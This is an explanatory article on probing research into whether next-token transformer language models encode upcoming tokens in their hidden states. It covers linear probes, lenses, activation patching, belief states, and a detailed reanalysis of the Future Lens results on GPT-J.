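# Do next-token language models internally represent several upcoming tokens? The evidence from probing

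## Next-token models, hidden states and probes

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each way a text might continue. Developers train most language models only to predict the next token, which is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. These are next-token models, while multi-token models are also trained to predict later tokens. To make each prediction, a model computes a series of long vectors, called hidden states, which hold more information than the task seems to require. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) used single hidden states to recover a fair share of the tokens two, three and four places ahead.

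This is odd, because the training score at each position depends only on the next token. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) write that one could reasonably expect a hidden state to contain only what helps predict the next token. Researchers have found this on certain synthetic tasks, but models of ordinary text behave differently, and it isn't obvious why. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) asked whether the extra information is a coincidence of the data or something the model computes for later use, making its current prediction somewhat less accurate.

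The answer also matters for oversight. If a model selects later words in its hidden states before producing them, people can't see this by reading the output. Ma and Rui (2026) warn in *Where's the Plan?* that tests of behaviour alone may then underestimate what the model does.

### One token at a time

Write a text as a sequence of tokens $x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_T$, and write $x_{\le t}$ for everything up to and including position $t$. A next-token model assigns the whole text a probability by multiplying its successive predictions:

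$$p(x) = \prod_t p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t})$$

The product starts at $t = 0$, where nothing precedes the first token. The factorisation is exact by the chain rule of probability, so a perfect next-token predictor would also be a perfect model of whole passages.

At each position, the model outputs a probability for every item in the vocabulary. Training reduces the loss, which is $-\log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t})$ averaged over positions, so each factor contributes a separate term. A position's term is about 0.69 if the model gave the true next token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. The term for position $t$ does not include $x_{t+2}$.

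Take the sentence "Madison Square Garden is located in New York City", and suppose for simplicity that each word is one token. At "in", the loss scores the prediction of "New". At the next position, the model receives the true word "New" as input, even if it gave that word little probability, and the loss scores the prediction of "York". Training on the true preceding tokens is called teacher forcing. *LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) notes that this makes training efficient, because a single pass over the text yields the loss at every position. It also means that the loss never directly tests whether the model could have produced "York" from the words up to "in".

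The offset $j$ is the distance from a position to a predicted token. From "in", "New" is at $j = 1$, "York" at $j = 2$ and "City" at $j = 3$.

When the model generates text, there is no true next token to feed in, so it picks one from its own distribution, appends it and runs again. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) describes greedy decoding as the simplest strategy.

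The meaning of "the token after next" depends on the decoding method. Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines the entire continuation, so the token at offset 2 is fixed before the model has written the one at offset 1. Under sampling, there is only a distribution over possible tokens until the draw happens. Pal and colleagues test hidden states against the model's own greedy continuations, as do Ma and Rui. Czinczoll and colleagues instead test them against the tokens that actually follow in web text. Because these targets differ, a hidden state can predict what the model will write better than it predicts what a human author wrote.

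### Layers, hidden states and attention

The models in question are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer first turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers and then passes it through a stack of $L$ layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer. GPT-J-6B, the open model that Pal and colleagues studied, has 28 layers, so a ten-token prompt produces 280 hidden states, each made up of 4,096 numbers.

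After the last layer, an output head, which is essentially one large matrix, converts the hidden state into a score for each vocabulary item. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Only the final hidden state at a position goes through the output head, and the resulting probabilities are the prediction for offset 1.

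Most of the computation in a layer happens separately at each position. Only attention moves information between positions, and only from earlier ones to later ones. Each position computes a key and a value from its hidden state. A later position compares its own query with all the earlier keys, converts the results into weights, and takes in the weighted average of the values. During generation, the program stores the keys and values in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

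Each hidden state therefore has two uses, as *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) describes. It helps compute the immediate prediction, and it produces cache entries that every later position reads. The loss at position $t$ scores only $x_{t+1}$, but the losses at positions $t+1$, $t+2$ and so on depend, through attention, on what the model computed at $t$. Training adjusts the weights for all of those losses together, so it can reward a computation at $t$ that helps only with later predictions. This does not establish whether training does so to any great extent in practice.

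The hidden state after the last layer feeds only the output head, and no later position attends to it. Any information it holds about tokens beyond the next one is most likely left over from earlier layers or a side effect of predicting the next token.

### Linear probes

A probe is a predictor that researchers train on a model's hidden states while leaving the model itself frozen. The usual choice for reading tokens is a linear probe:

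$$f(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $W$ is a matrix with one row per vocabulary item, and $b$ is a vector with one number per item. The probe scores each candidate token by a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probe has the same basic form as the model's output head, but its target can be the token at any offset. It is small only relative to the model. For GPT-J, which has a vocabulary of 50,400 items and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, $W$ has about 206 million entries.

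Researchers train a separate probe for each combination of layer and offset. To build one for offset 2 at layer 14, for example, they run a large amount of text through the model and save the layer-14 hidden state at each position, together with the token two places on. They then adjust $W$ and $b$ to give those tokens high probability, using the same kind of loss that trained the model. Finally, they test the probe on text it hasn't seen. Common measures are top-1 accuracy, which is how often the probe's first guess is right, and top-5 accuracy, which is how often the right token is among its first five guesses.

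The amount of data varies widely. For their test on general text, Ma and Rui trained on 1,000 sequences and tested on another 200, or roughly 21,000 tokens. Czinczoll and colleagues used up to two million positions for each offset, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline, because language is predictable enough for simple methods to score well above zero. The easiest baseline to beat is a unigram model, which uses only how common each token is. A bigram model is harder to beat because it uses counts of which token tends to follow which. Pal and colleagues built one from 900,000 documents, and it correctly predicted 20.1% of the tokens at offset 2. A probe that scored 20% on the same test would give no reason to think the hidden state holds anything beyond what token-pair counts supply.

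More subtly, the probe may learn the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an earlier language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. Random tags have no linguistic content for the model to represent, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag.

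A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags. A probe with one extra, nonlinear layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it was far better at memorising but hardly any better at the real task. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the nonlinear one. This is a good argument for linear probes, though the 71.2% on random tags shows that they also memorise a lot.

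A probe for later tokens can also learn to make the prediction itself. A hidden state usually reveals which token the model has just read, and a probe with 200 million weights is large enough to learn which tokens tend to appear two places after it. One remedy is to choose a target that the probe can't compute by itself. In an experiment on artificial data, Wu and colleagues probed for a rapidly oscillating sine of the input number. That quantity has almost no linear relation to the input, so a linear probe could find it only if the model had already computed it. Natural text has no target that clean, but comparing models helps. Czinczoll and colleagues probed all their models on exactly the same positions, so a difference in accuracy points to the hidden states rather than the probe or the text.

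Even a well-controlled probe establishes only that someone can decode the information. It can't establish that the model uses it.

### Lenses, patching and sparse features

Several other tools for reading or altering hidden states recur in this research.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output head to a hidden state from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, and shows which next token the model favours at that depth. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found it unreliable. For two of the models tested, BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top guess in more than half the layers was often the input token.

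The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues inserts a learned correction, $A_\ell h + b_\ell$, between the hidden state and the output head, with a separate $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ for each layer. The matrix $A_\ell$ is only $d \times d$, about 17 million entries for a model of GPT-J's width. They train the correction to match the model's own final prediction rather than the true next token, which discourages the lens from learning things about language that the model hasn't learned. Both lenses give predictions for the next token, offset 1.

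Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its hidden states. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a version in which the experimenter replaces some of the model's internal values during one run with values saved from a run on a different input, then observes how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example, in which a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If patching in a single hidden state from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" shifts the output towards "Paris", that state carried enough information to cause the shift. Because any disturbance might change the output, good experiments include controls. In their study of rhyme, Ma and Rui also patched in a vector of zeros and a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather, and both steered the model to the new rhyme rarely, if at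 all.

A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that breaks a hidden state into parts that a person may be able to interpret. It learns to rebuild each hidden state from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. *What's the plan?* (Maar et al., 2026) describes one direction in the model Gemma 2 9B that is active on words rhyming with "light" and on the line break after a first line of verse that ends in such a word. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats these directions only as candidates, because it takes further evidence to match them to features the model really has.

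### Converting the papers' offsets

Researchers number later tokens differently, so a result described as "one token ahead" may concern either the next token or the one after it. The table converts four papers' indices to the offset $j$.

| Work | Its index | Next token ($j = 1$) | Token after next ($j = 2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | $N = j - 1$ | $N = 0$ | $N = 1$ |
| Rofin and colleagues | $k = j - 1$ | $k = 0$ | $k = 1$ |
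| Ma and Rui | $k = j$ | $k = 1$ | $k = 2$ |
| Czinczoll and colleagues | $k = j$ | $k = 1$ | $k = 2$ |

Rofin and colleagues also use $k$ to number layers, and Czinczoll and colleagues also use it for the number of positions ahead that a model's training target reaches.

Offsets count tokens, not words, and models divide text into tokens differently. At the end of a line of verse, Gemma 3 encodes the comma and the line break as two tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama 3 encode them as one. So the same upcoming word can be at offset 3 in one model and offset 2 in another.

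## What it means for a hidden state to represent later tokens

When researchers write that a hidden state "represents" upcoming tokens, they can mean several things. Take the state at "in" from "Madison Square Garden is located in", and the token "York" at offset 2. There are at least four possible claims:

- A reader, meaning a probe or any other decoder, can recover "York" from the state more often than a good baseline can.
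- The state holds a joint forecast, in which "York" goes with "New", rather than a separate list of likely tokens for each offset.
- The model computed the information at "in" because it would help with predictions at later positions.
- The model's output depends on the information, so changing it would change the later text.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) similarly asks for separate evidence of future-directed content, the computation that produces it, and its effect on a model's choice.

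### A worked example

Suppose a next-token model gives "New" a probability of 0.5, "Los" 0.4 and "Paris" 0.1 after some prefix. After "New", it gives "York" 0.7 and "Orleans" 0.3. "Angeles" always follows "Los", and a full stop always follows "Paris".

The model outputs a distribution only for offset 1, but its predictions imply one for offset 2:

$$p(x_{t+2} \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_{y} p(x_{t+2} \mid x_{\le t}, y)\, p(y \mid x_{\le t})$$

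Here $y$ is the token in between, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This calculation is called marginalisation, and its result is the marginal forecast for offset 2. It gives "Angeles" a probability of 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, "York" 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, "Orleans" 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and the full stop 0.1 × 1 = 0.10.

The formula describes what the model implies when run again, not what any one hidden state stores. Evaluating it requires appending each candidate for $y$ to the prefix and running the model on the result, which takes three extra runs in this example. With GPT-J's full vocabulary, it would take 50,400 extra runs for offset 2 and about 2.5 billion for offset 3. *On Multi-Token Prediction for Efficient LLM Inference* (Mehra, Alonso Garcia and Mauch, 2025) uses the formula to get two tokens at once from next-token models. It reduces the number of extra runs by trying only the most probable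 candidates, up to 99% of the total probability.

In each extra run the model receives $y$ as input, so it can work out what follows "Los" without having stored anything about "Angeles" beforehand. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that this information can be missing from the final-layer state, using a language of two equally likely sequences, ACA and BCB. The second token is always C, so a perfect next-token predictor can have the same final-layer state after A as after B. A probe on that state can then predict the token at offset 2 with at most 50% accuracy, but marginalisation still predicts it with certainty because the extra run has the whole prefix as input.

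### Separate forecasts and joint forecasts

Taking the most probable token at each offset gives "New Angeles", which has probability zero. Both marginal forecasts are correct, but they leave out which first token goes with which second token. Drawing the two tokens independently has the same problem:

| Pair | Probability under the model | Probability if drawn independently |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 0.40 | 0.16 |
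| New York | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| New Orleans | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Paris, full stop | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| New Angeles | 0 | 0.20 |
| All other pairs | 0 | 0.38 |

So 58% of independent draws would be pairs that the model never writes, and "New Angeles" would be the most common pair of all. The usual loss averages 2.19 per pair for the independent forecast and 1.25 for the true joint distribution. Training can't close that gap by improving the separate forecasts. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that the error remains even when every marginal is exact.

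Systems that generate several tokens in parallel also have this problem. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2017) gives the example of translating "Thank you" into German. Both "Danke schön" and "Vielen Dank" are correct, so a model that chooses each word independently must also allow "Danke Dank". *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an example closer to the one above, in which a model mixes San Diego and New York into "San York". The same model gets the names right when it generates one token at a time.

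Separate probes for each offset test only marginal forecasts, however accurate they are. Testing for a joint forecast requires checking how the forecast for offset 2 changes with the token at offset 1. Given the same hidden state, a probe should favour "York" if the token at offset 1 is "New" and "Angeles" if it is "Los". The natural baseline is a probe that receives the intermediate token but not the state, since "Los" alone is enough to guess "Angeles". Greedy continuations can't distinguish joint from marginal forecasts because each prefix has only one, so probes that get every offset right separately also get the whole sequence right.

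Hu and colleagues set a more demanding standard, the belief state. This is a vector from which one can sample the entire rest of the text with the correct probabilities. Even perfect forecasts at every offset don't guarantee it. Their counterexample is a language with four equally likely sequences: DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA. After either first token, A and B are equally likely at offset 1 and at offset 2, so a model can make ideal forecasts for both offsets from the same state whether it has read D or S. That state isn't a belief state, because it doesn't record whether the next two tokens will match, as they do after D, or differ, as they do after S.

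These proofs show only what training allows, which may differ from what it usually produces. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) found that small next-token models trained on artificial data encode belief states. They generated the data from hidden Markov models, which emit tokens while moving between a few unobserved states. For any prefix, one can calculate the exact probability of each unobserved state. These probabilities make up the belief state, and they determine the distribution over all later tokens. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's hidden states to these probabilities.

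For a process with three unobserved states, the map worked well on the last layer alone. A second process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both, so different situations often share the same next-token forecast. For this process, the last layer didn't contain the full belief state, but all the layers together did. Distances between the recovered points closely matched distances between the true belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$) and matched distances between next-token forecasts much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). This is good evidence for joint forecasts in small models with tiny vocabularies. The test is hard to repeat on ordinary text because nobody can calculate the correct belief state to compare with.

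### The choice of target sets the ceiling

Suppose the test text in the worked example is sampled from the model. A predictor of the token at offset 2 does best by always answering "Angeles", which is right 40% of the time. No predictor that sees only the prefix can do better, because the model hasn't yet sampled the token at offset 1. In general, the highest possible top-1 accuracy is the probability of the most likely token in the marginal forecast, averaged over prefixes.

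On the model's greedy continuation, the ceiling is 100%. The model always produces "New York", so a reader that always predicts "York" is always right. That reader would score 35% on sampled text, while one that always predicts "Angeles" would score zero on the greedy continuation. A score of 38% would thus be close to perfect on sampled text but poor on the greedy continuation. The ceiling also depends on the accuracy measure. Top-5 accuracy can reach 100% in this example even on sampled text, because only four tokens are possible at offset 2.

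For human-written text, the ceiling depends on how predictable the writing is, and nobody knows it exactly, so a low score may only mean that the text is hard to predict. Uncertainty can also lower scores on greedy continuations. At offset 2, the best method of Pal and colleagues was right 26% of the time when GPT-J's confidence in its next token was below 30%, and 95% of the time when it was above 90%. This is probably because the top tokens are nearly tied when the model is unsure, so a method has to reproduce tiny differences in probability to predict the greedy choice. Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably favours predictable text.

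High scores, in turn, may reflect only common phrases such as "Rio de Janeiro", which a simple baseline also predicts. *Conditional probing* (2021) proposes measuring what a hidden state adds to such a baseline:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; h]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; 0])$$

$B$ is the baseline information, such as the identity of the last few tokens, and $h$ is the hidden state. One probe receives both, while the other receives $B$ with zeros in place of $h$. The difference in their performance measures what $h$ adds to $B$. If $B$ already predicts "Janeiro", that prediction doesn't count toward the hidden state's contribution.

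Paired texts are another control. Sion built pairs of simple worlds described in text. The model's choice and the candidate paths were the same in both worlds, but a different unchosen path continued in each. A reader with access only to the shared parts must give the same answer for both worlds, so its accuracy can't exceed 50%. A similar control would work for ordinary text. "Madison Square Garden is located in" and "The Golden Gate Bridge is located in" end with the same three words, so a table based on those words can't predict both cities.

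### One state or the whole prefix

Pal and colleagues read one hidden state at a time, while other researchers use many at once. Mehra and colleagues add prediction heads, copied from the model's last layer, that can attend to the states at every position in the prefix. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compresses the states from all prefix positions and every layer but the last.

Predicting later tokens from a single hidden state is more informative than predicting them from the states at every position in the prefix, because the model must have gathered the relevant information in one place. The text itself can be recovered almost directly from the full set of states, especially in early layers. A powerful enough probe could therefore use them to run its own language model, and its success would show only that the later tokens are predictable from the text so far.

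A probe's failure to recover later tokens from a single hidden state is less informative than a success, because the information may be elsewhere. Later positions can attend directly to earlier ones, so the model doesn't have to copy everything forward. In a couplet, for example, the sound to rhyme with may stay in the hidden states at the last word of the first line until the model uses it. The information may also be spread over several layers, as in the second experiment by Shai and colleagues.

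Sion points out that a failed probe is evidence only about that probe and the cases tested, not about everything in the model. In one of Sion's tests, a probe for the path not chosen was right 52.1% of the time, where chance was 50%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and Sion doesn't conclude from it that the model lacked the information.

### Weak and strong probes

A transformer computes its hidden states from the prefix, so they can't contain information that the prefix lacks. What the layers change is how easy the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes this precise by measuring information relative to a family of permitted predictors, $\mathcal{V}$:

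$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to x) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(x) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(x \mid h)$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(x)$ is the lowest average loss that predictors in the family $\mathcal{V}$ can reach on the token $x$ without the hidden state $h$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(x \mid h)$ is the lowest they can reach with it. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear probes, the difference between the two is the information about $x$ that a weighted sum can extract from $h$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the difference is the ordinary mutual information, which further processing of $h$ cannot increase.

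Researchers disagree about how complex a probe should be. Hewitt and Liang favour probes that are bad at memorising random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that this limits the probe needlessly, and that more complex probes lower the risk of misjudging what a model has learned. That argument is reasonable for parts of speech but riskier for later tokens, because a large probe may learn to predict them by itself.

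Pal and colleagues' best method is a strong reader in this sense. It inserts the hidden state into a new run of GPT-J, and the remaining layers process it. As they define the method, the new run also receives the tokens that GPT-J generated in between, so it already has "New" when it predicts "York". The method's success shows that the state contains enough information for GPT-J to continue the text, but not that the state already represented "York" explicitly. A successful linear probe is better evidence of that, though a linear probe may miss information that isn't encoded linearly.

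### Whether the model computed it for later use

A hidden state can contain information about a later token because predicting the next token requires it. In English, for example, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound of the following word. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, asked three language models to translate a Chinese sentence ending in an invented token, and varied only the part of the token's input vector that separates vowel sounds from consonant sounds. Changing it moved the models' preference after "I saw" from "a" towards "an". Further experiments showed that, just before the article, the models predict the noun and use its sound to choose the article.

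A probe can decode the noun at offset 2, and that information affects the output. But the model needs it to predict the token at offset 1, so neither finding shows that the model was preparing for later positions.

Showing that a model computes a feature for later positions takes two further pieces of evidence. The first is that the next prediction doesn't need the feature. Rofin and colleagues call a feature useless for next-token prediction if some optimal next-token predictor doesn't use it. The second is that the losses at later positions caused the model to learn the feature. Researchers can test this by blocking the influence of those losses during training or by tracing that influence. They use this evidence to try to distinguish pre-caching, in which the model computes features for later positions, from breadcrumbs, which are features that merely happen to help there. Because the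 model applies the same weights at every position, a feature can also appear at positions where it isn't useful.

A model can also compute something for later use and then not use it. In Wu and colleagues' sine experiment, models learned to compute the sine in advance even in a version where a later prediction required it only about one time in ten.

### Whether the output depends on it

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but the model wouldn't need to plan anything. In real models too, a probe can read information that the model makes little use of. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes work in which researchers took a property that probes could read well, removed it from the hidden states, and found that the model's performance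 didn't necessarily fall by much.

To show that a later token depends on a hidden state, researchers must intervene on the state, for example by activation patching, and find that the token changes as predicted when control interventions don't change it that way. A probe can decode a later token even when such an intervention fails. Hanna and Ameisen probed for the animal that a model would introduce in the next sentence of a story. The probes did well on several models, but patching in the states from another prompt's last token produced that prompt's animal in under 10% of cases.

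A later token can depend on an earlier representation without the model having planned for it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" at the token "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so the representation needn't have influenced the choice of "is", as planning would require.

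In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) turn this distinction into a test. They look for internal features that promote a particular later token, suppress them early on, and let the model write the text again. They count the case as planning only if the next token changes, at least one of the words in between changes, and the later token disappears. If suppression works only immediately before the later token, they call it improvisation. They leave some cases undecided, such as when the later token already appears in the prompt or the intervention turns the output into nonsense.

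## Reading several tokens from one hidden state: the Future Lens experiments

*Future Lens* tests whether a method can recover later tokens from one token's hidden state at a single layer. Pal and colleagues report doing so for GPT-J-6B with more than 48% accuracy. The figure is sound, but the method that achieved it also used input other than the hidden state.

Future Lens began as a study of memorisation. In an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Opening AI's Black Box*, Koyena Pal, the paper's first author, said she had seen models reproduce 11 to 20 tokens of training data, such as licence codes, from a prompt of a few tokens. That led her to ask whether the hidden state just before a short phrase like "New York City" already encodes the whole phrase. She kept GPT-J because she was already using it and it ran on a single graphics processor.

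The hidden state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ is $h_{\ell,t}$, and $p_j$ is the distribution that GPT-J outputs for the token $j$ positions after $t$ as it continues the text greedily. If the text is "Madison Square Garden is located in" and $t$ is the position of "in", the top tokens of $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are "New", "York" and "City". Pal and colleagues built four readers, each designed to reproduce $p_j$ from $h_{\ell,t}$.

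### Two linear readers

One reader maps the hidden state directly to the vocabulary:

$$\hat p_j = \mathrm{softmax}\big(g_{\ell,j}(h_{\ell,t})\big)$$

Here $g_{\ell,j}$ is linear, so this is an ordinary linear probe. With 28 layers and four offsets, there are 112 of them.

The other linear reader keeps GPT-J's output head, $D$, and predicts what to feed into it:

$$\hat h_{L,\,t+j-1} = f_{\ell,j}(h_{\ell,t}), \qquad \hat p_j = D(\hat h_{L,\,t+j-1})$$

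GPT-J predicts "York" from its final-layer state at "New", one position after "in". For offset 2, the map $f$ therefore estimates that state from the state at "in". This extends the tuned lens to later positions. The map has far fewer weights than the vocabulary map because it doesn't have to learn how vectors correspond to tokens. Pal expected the vocabulary map to need much more data for this reason, and was surprised when the two did about equally well.

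### Two readers that use GPT-J itself

The remaining readers transplant the hidden state into a new run of GPT-J. With a fixed prompt, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run GPT-J on "Madison Square Garden is located in" and save the state at "in" after, say, layer 14.
2. Run GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". After layer 14, replace the state at the prompt's last token with the saved one.
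3. Let the remaining 14 layers finish, and check whether the output favours "New".
4. For offset 2, add "New" after the prompt and check whether the output then favours "York". For offset 3, add "New York" and check for "City".

If the prompt is $c_1, \ldots, c_M$, then

$$\hat p_j = G\big(c_1, \ldots, c_M, x_{t+1}, \ldots, x_{t+j-1} \;\big\|\; h_{\ell,M} := h_{\ell,t}\big)$$

where $G$ is GPT-J, the tokens $x_{t+1}, \ldots, x_{t+j-1}$ are its own greedy continuation of the original text, and the part after the bars is the replacement. The new run never sees "Madison Square Garden". Whatever it gets from the original text must come from the transplanted state or the added tokens.

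Pal and colleagues report four such prompts. They tried others, including a single full stop and an opening bracket, but none worked well. In the interview, David Bau, who leads the research group, compared the procedure to sticking a probe into someone's brain at random and hoping the person smells bananas.

The last reader replaces the words of the prompt with ten vectors that training can adjust freely, known as a soft prompt. GPT-J's weights stay frozen, and the vectors change to minimise

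$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p_j \,;\, p_j)$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they match. Each layer gets its own soft prompt. For the main results, Pal and colleagues trained the prompts only for offset 2 and used them at every offset. When they tried to translate a learned prompt back into words, they got gibberish.

A soft prompt has 40,960 adjustable numbers, about 5,000 times fewer than the vocabulary map, so it can't store much about language. However, the soft-prompt method also uses GPT-J's remaining layers to read the hidden state.

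### The data and the scores

The texts come from the Pile, GPT-J's 825-gigabyte training set. Pal and colleagues trained the linear readers on 100,000 sampled positions, each preceded by an average of 518 tokens, and used 10,000 of these positions for the soft prompts. They tested on another 1,000 positions. For both training and testing, they kept only positions where GPT-J correctly predicted the next token, to simplify the analysis.

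The Future Lens experiments use two measures. Precision@k is how often the reader's top guess is among GPT-J's own top $k$ tokens. This reverses the usual top-$k$ accuracy, which would check whether GPT-J's top token is among the reader's top $k$ guesses. At $k = 1$, both are plain accuracy. Surprisal is $-\log p_j$ of the reader's top guess, so it is low when GPT-J assigns that guess a high probability.

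The table gives the best accuracy for each reader, with the best surprisal in brackets:

| Reader | Input | $j=1$ | $j=2$ | $j=3$ | $j=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to vocabulary | State | 85.7% (0.9) | 27.5% (15.3) | 19.4% (14.4) | 14.7% (14.2) |
| Linear map to final-layer state | State | 98.0% (0.8) | 29.2% (14.1) | 19.0% (13.2) | 15.8% (13.1) |
| Fixed prompt | State and intervening tokens | 97.0% (0.6) | 20.8% (8.8) | 30.0% (6.5) | 36.5% (5.7) |
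| Learned prompt | State and intervening tokens | 97.0% (0.6) | 48.4% (4.5) | 43.7% (4.4) | 46.9% (3.9) |
| Bigram model | Token counts | – | 20.1% | – | – |

The 97% result is for the next token. This is easy to misread as the result at offset 2, because the published table has four columns of numbers but only three headings.

With 1,000 test positions, these accuracies have a margin of error of up to about three percentage points. The two linear readers are therefore indistinguishable beyond the next token, and the learned prompt's dip at offset 3 may be noise. Reporting the best of 28 layers probably also raises the scores a little.

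The surprisals suggest that when the linear readers are wrong, they often give the correct token a very low probability. Assuming natural logarithms, a surprisal of 4.5 corresponds to a probability of about 1%, and one of 14.1 to less than one in a million. One likely reason is that a linear reader never receives the token at offset 1, so it may predict "Angeles" after GPT-J has already generated "New". The readers that use GPT-J do receive "New", so almost any token GPT-J predicts next will at least fit.

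### How much comes from the hidden state

The paper's abstract attributes the 48% to "a single hidden state", although the reader had also received the token at offset 1. Pal confirmed in the interview that her team supplied the correct earlier tokens when testing offsets 3 and 4. She explained that once one token is wrong, the later ones will almost certainly be wrong too.

This is a reasonable way to test each offset, but it makes the scores hard to compare with those of the linear readers. The fair comparison is with a reader that gets the same intervening tokens but no hidden state. Pal and colleagues don't report one, though their other results give a rough idea of how it would perform.

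At offset 2, the bigram model is a good substitute for the learned-prompt reader without the hidden state. The paper doesn't specify which token the bigram model starts from. It presumably predicts "York" from "New", because Pal said that offsets 3 and 4 would have required three-token and four-token counts, which were too large to compute. The soft prompt is the same for every text, so without the hidden state the learned-prompt reader would also have to predict from "New" alone. No method limited to that one token should do much better than the bigram counts, so most of the gap between 20.1% and 48.4% must come from the hidden state.

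The evidence is weaker at offsets 3 and 4, where the reader is given two and three tokens of the real continuation and there is no baseline from token counts. The fixed prompt can serve as a rough baseline. Its accuracy at offset 2 is 20.8%, almost exactly the bigram score, as one would expect if GPT-J ignored the transplanted state and predicted from "New" alone. Its accuracy then rises to 30.0% at offset 3 and 36.5% at offset 4, while the linear readers' accuracy falls. The added text probably explains the rise, since later tokens don't become easier to read from the same state.

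The learned prompt's lead over the fixed prompt shrinks from 27.6 points at offset 2 to 13.7 and 10.4 at the next two offsets. If the fixed prompt makes no use of the state, these leads estimate what the state adds. They could be too high, because training may also have taught the learned prompt to make better use of the intervening tokens. Pal and colleagues report an average lead of 24.8 points over the "best baseline method". That is close to the average lead over the better linear reader at each offset, which gets no intervening tokens. The average lead over the fixed prompt is about 17 points.

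An experiment in the paper's appendix fits this account. Soft prompts trained for offset 2 also worked well at the other offsets, but prompts trained for other offsets did poorly at offset 2. Pal and colleagues don't explain this, but it may be because a prompt trained for offset 4 can use three intervening tokens and so depends less on extracting information from the state.

The linear readers give a cleaner measure of how much information the state alone makes available, which is modest. At offset 2, the better one is right 29.2% of the time, and some of that accuracy may come from information about the next token. A probe that only decoded "New" and had learned that "York" often follows would score about as well as the bigram model, which is right 20.1% of the time at offset 2. The remaining gap of roughly nine points needs another explanation. The accuracies at offsets 3 and 4, 19.0%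 and 15.8%, are hard to interpret because the paper has no equivalent baseline for predicting a token three or four places away without seeing those in between.

Because the correct tokens are supplied, the scores also don't measure how often a reader could recover a whole phrase. Multiplying the learned prompt's accuracies at offsets 2, 3 and 4 gives about 10%, which would be the rate of getting all three right if errors were independent. The true rate is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in texts that are hard to predict, but it can't exceed the lowest of the three accuracies, 43.7%.

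The same setup could have tested for a joint forecast. After transplanting the state, one could append a plausible token other than the one GPT-J would choose, then check whether the following prediction changes to match what GPT-J would write after that token in the original text. Pal and colleagues appended only the greedy continuation.

### Why accuracy peaks in the middle layers

The learned prompt works best on states from layer 14, halfway through the network, while accuracy for the next token peaks at the last layer. Pal and colleagues say this suggests that the middle layers encode the information about later tokens. In the interview, Bau said the decline in accuracy after the middle layers suggests that the late layers erase some of this information and use the space for something else.

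A transplanted state can gather nothing more from "Madison Square Garden", because the new run doesn't contain those words. The rise in accuracy from layer 3 to layer 14 therefore suggests that, over those layers, the state at "in" collects useful information from the earlier text.

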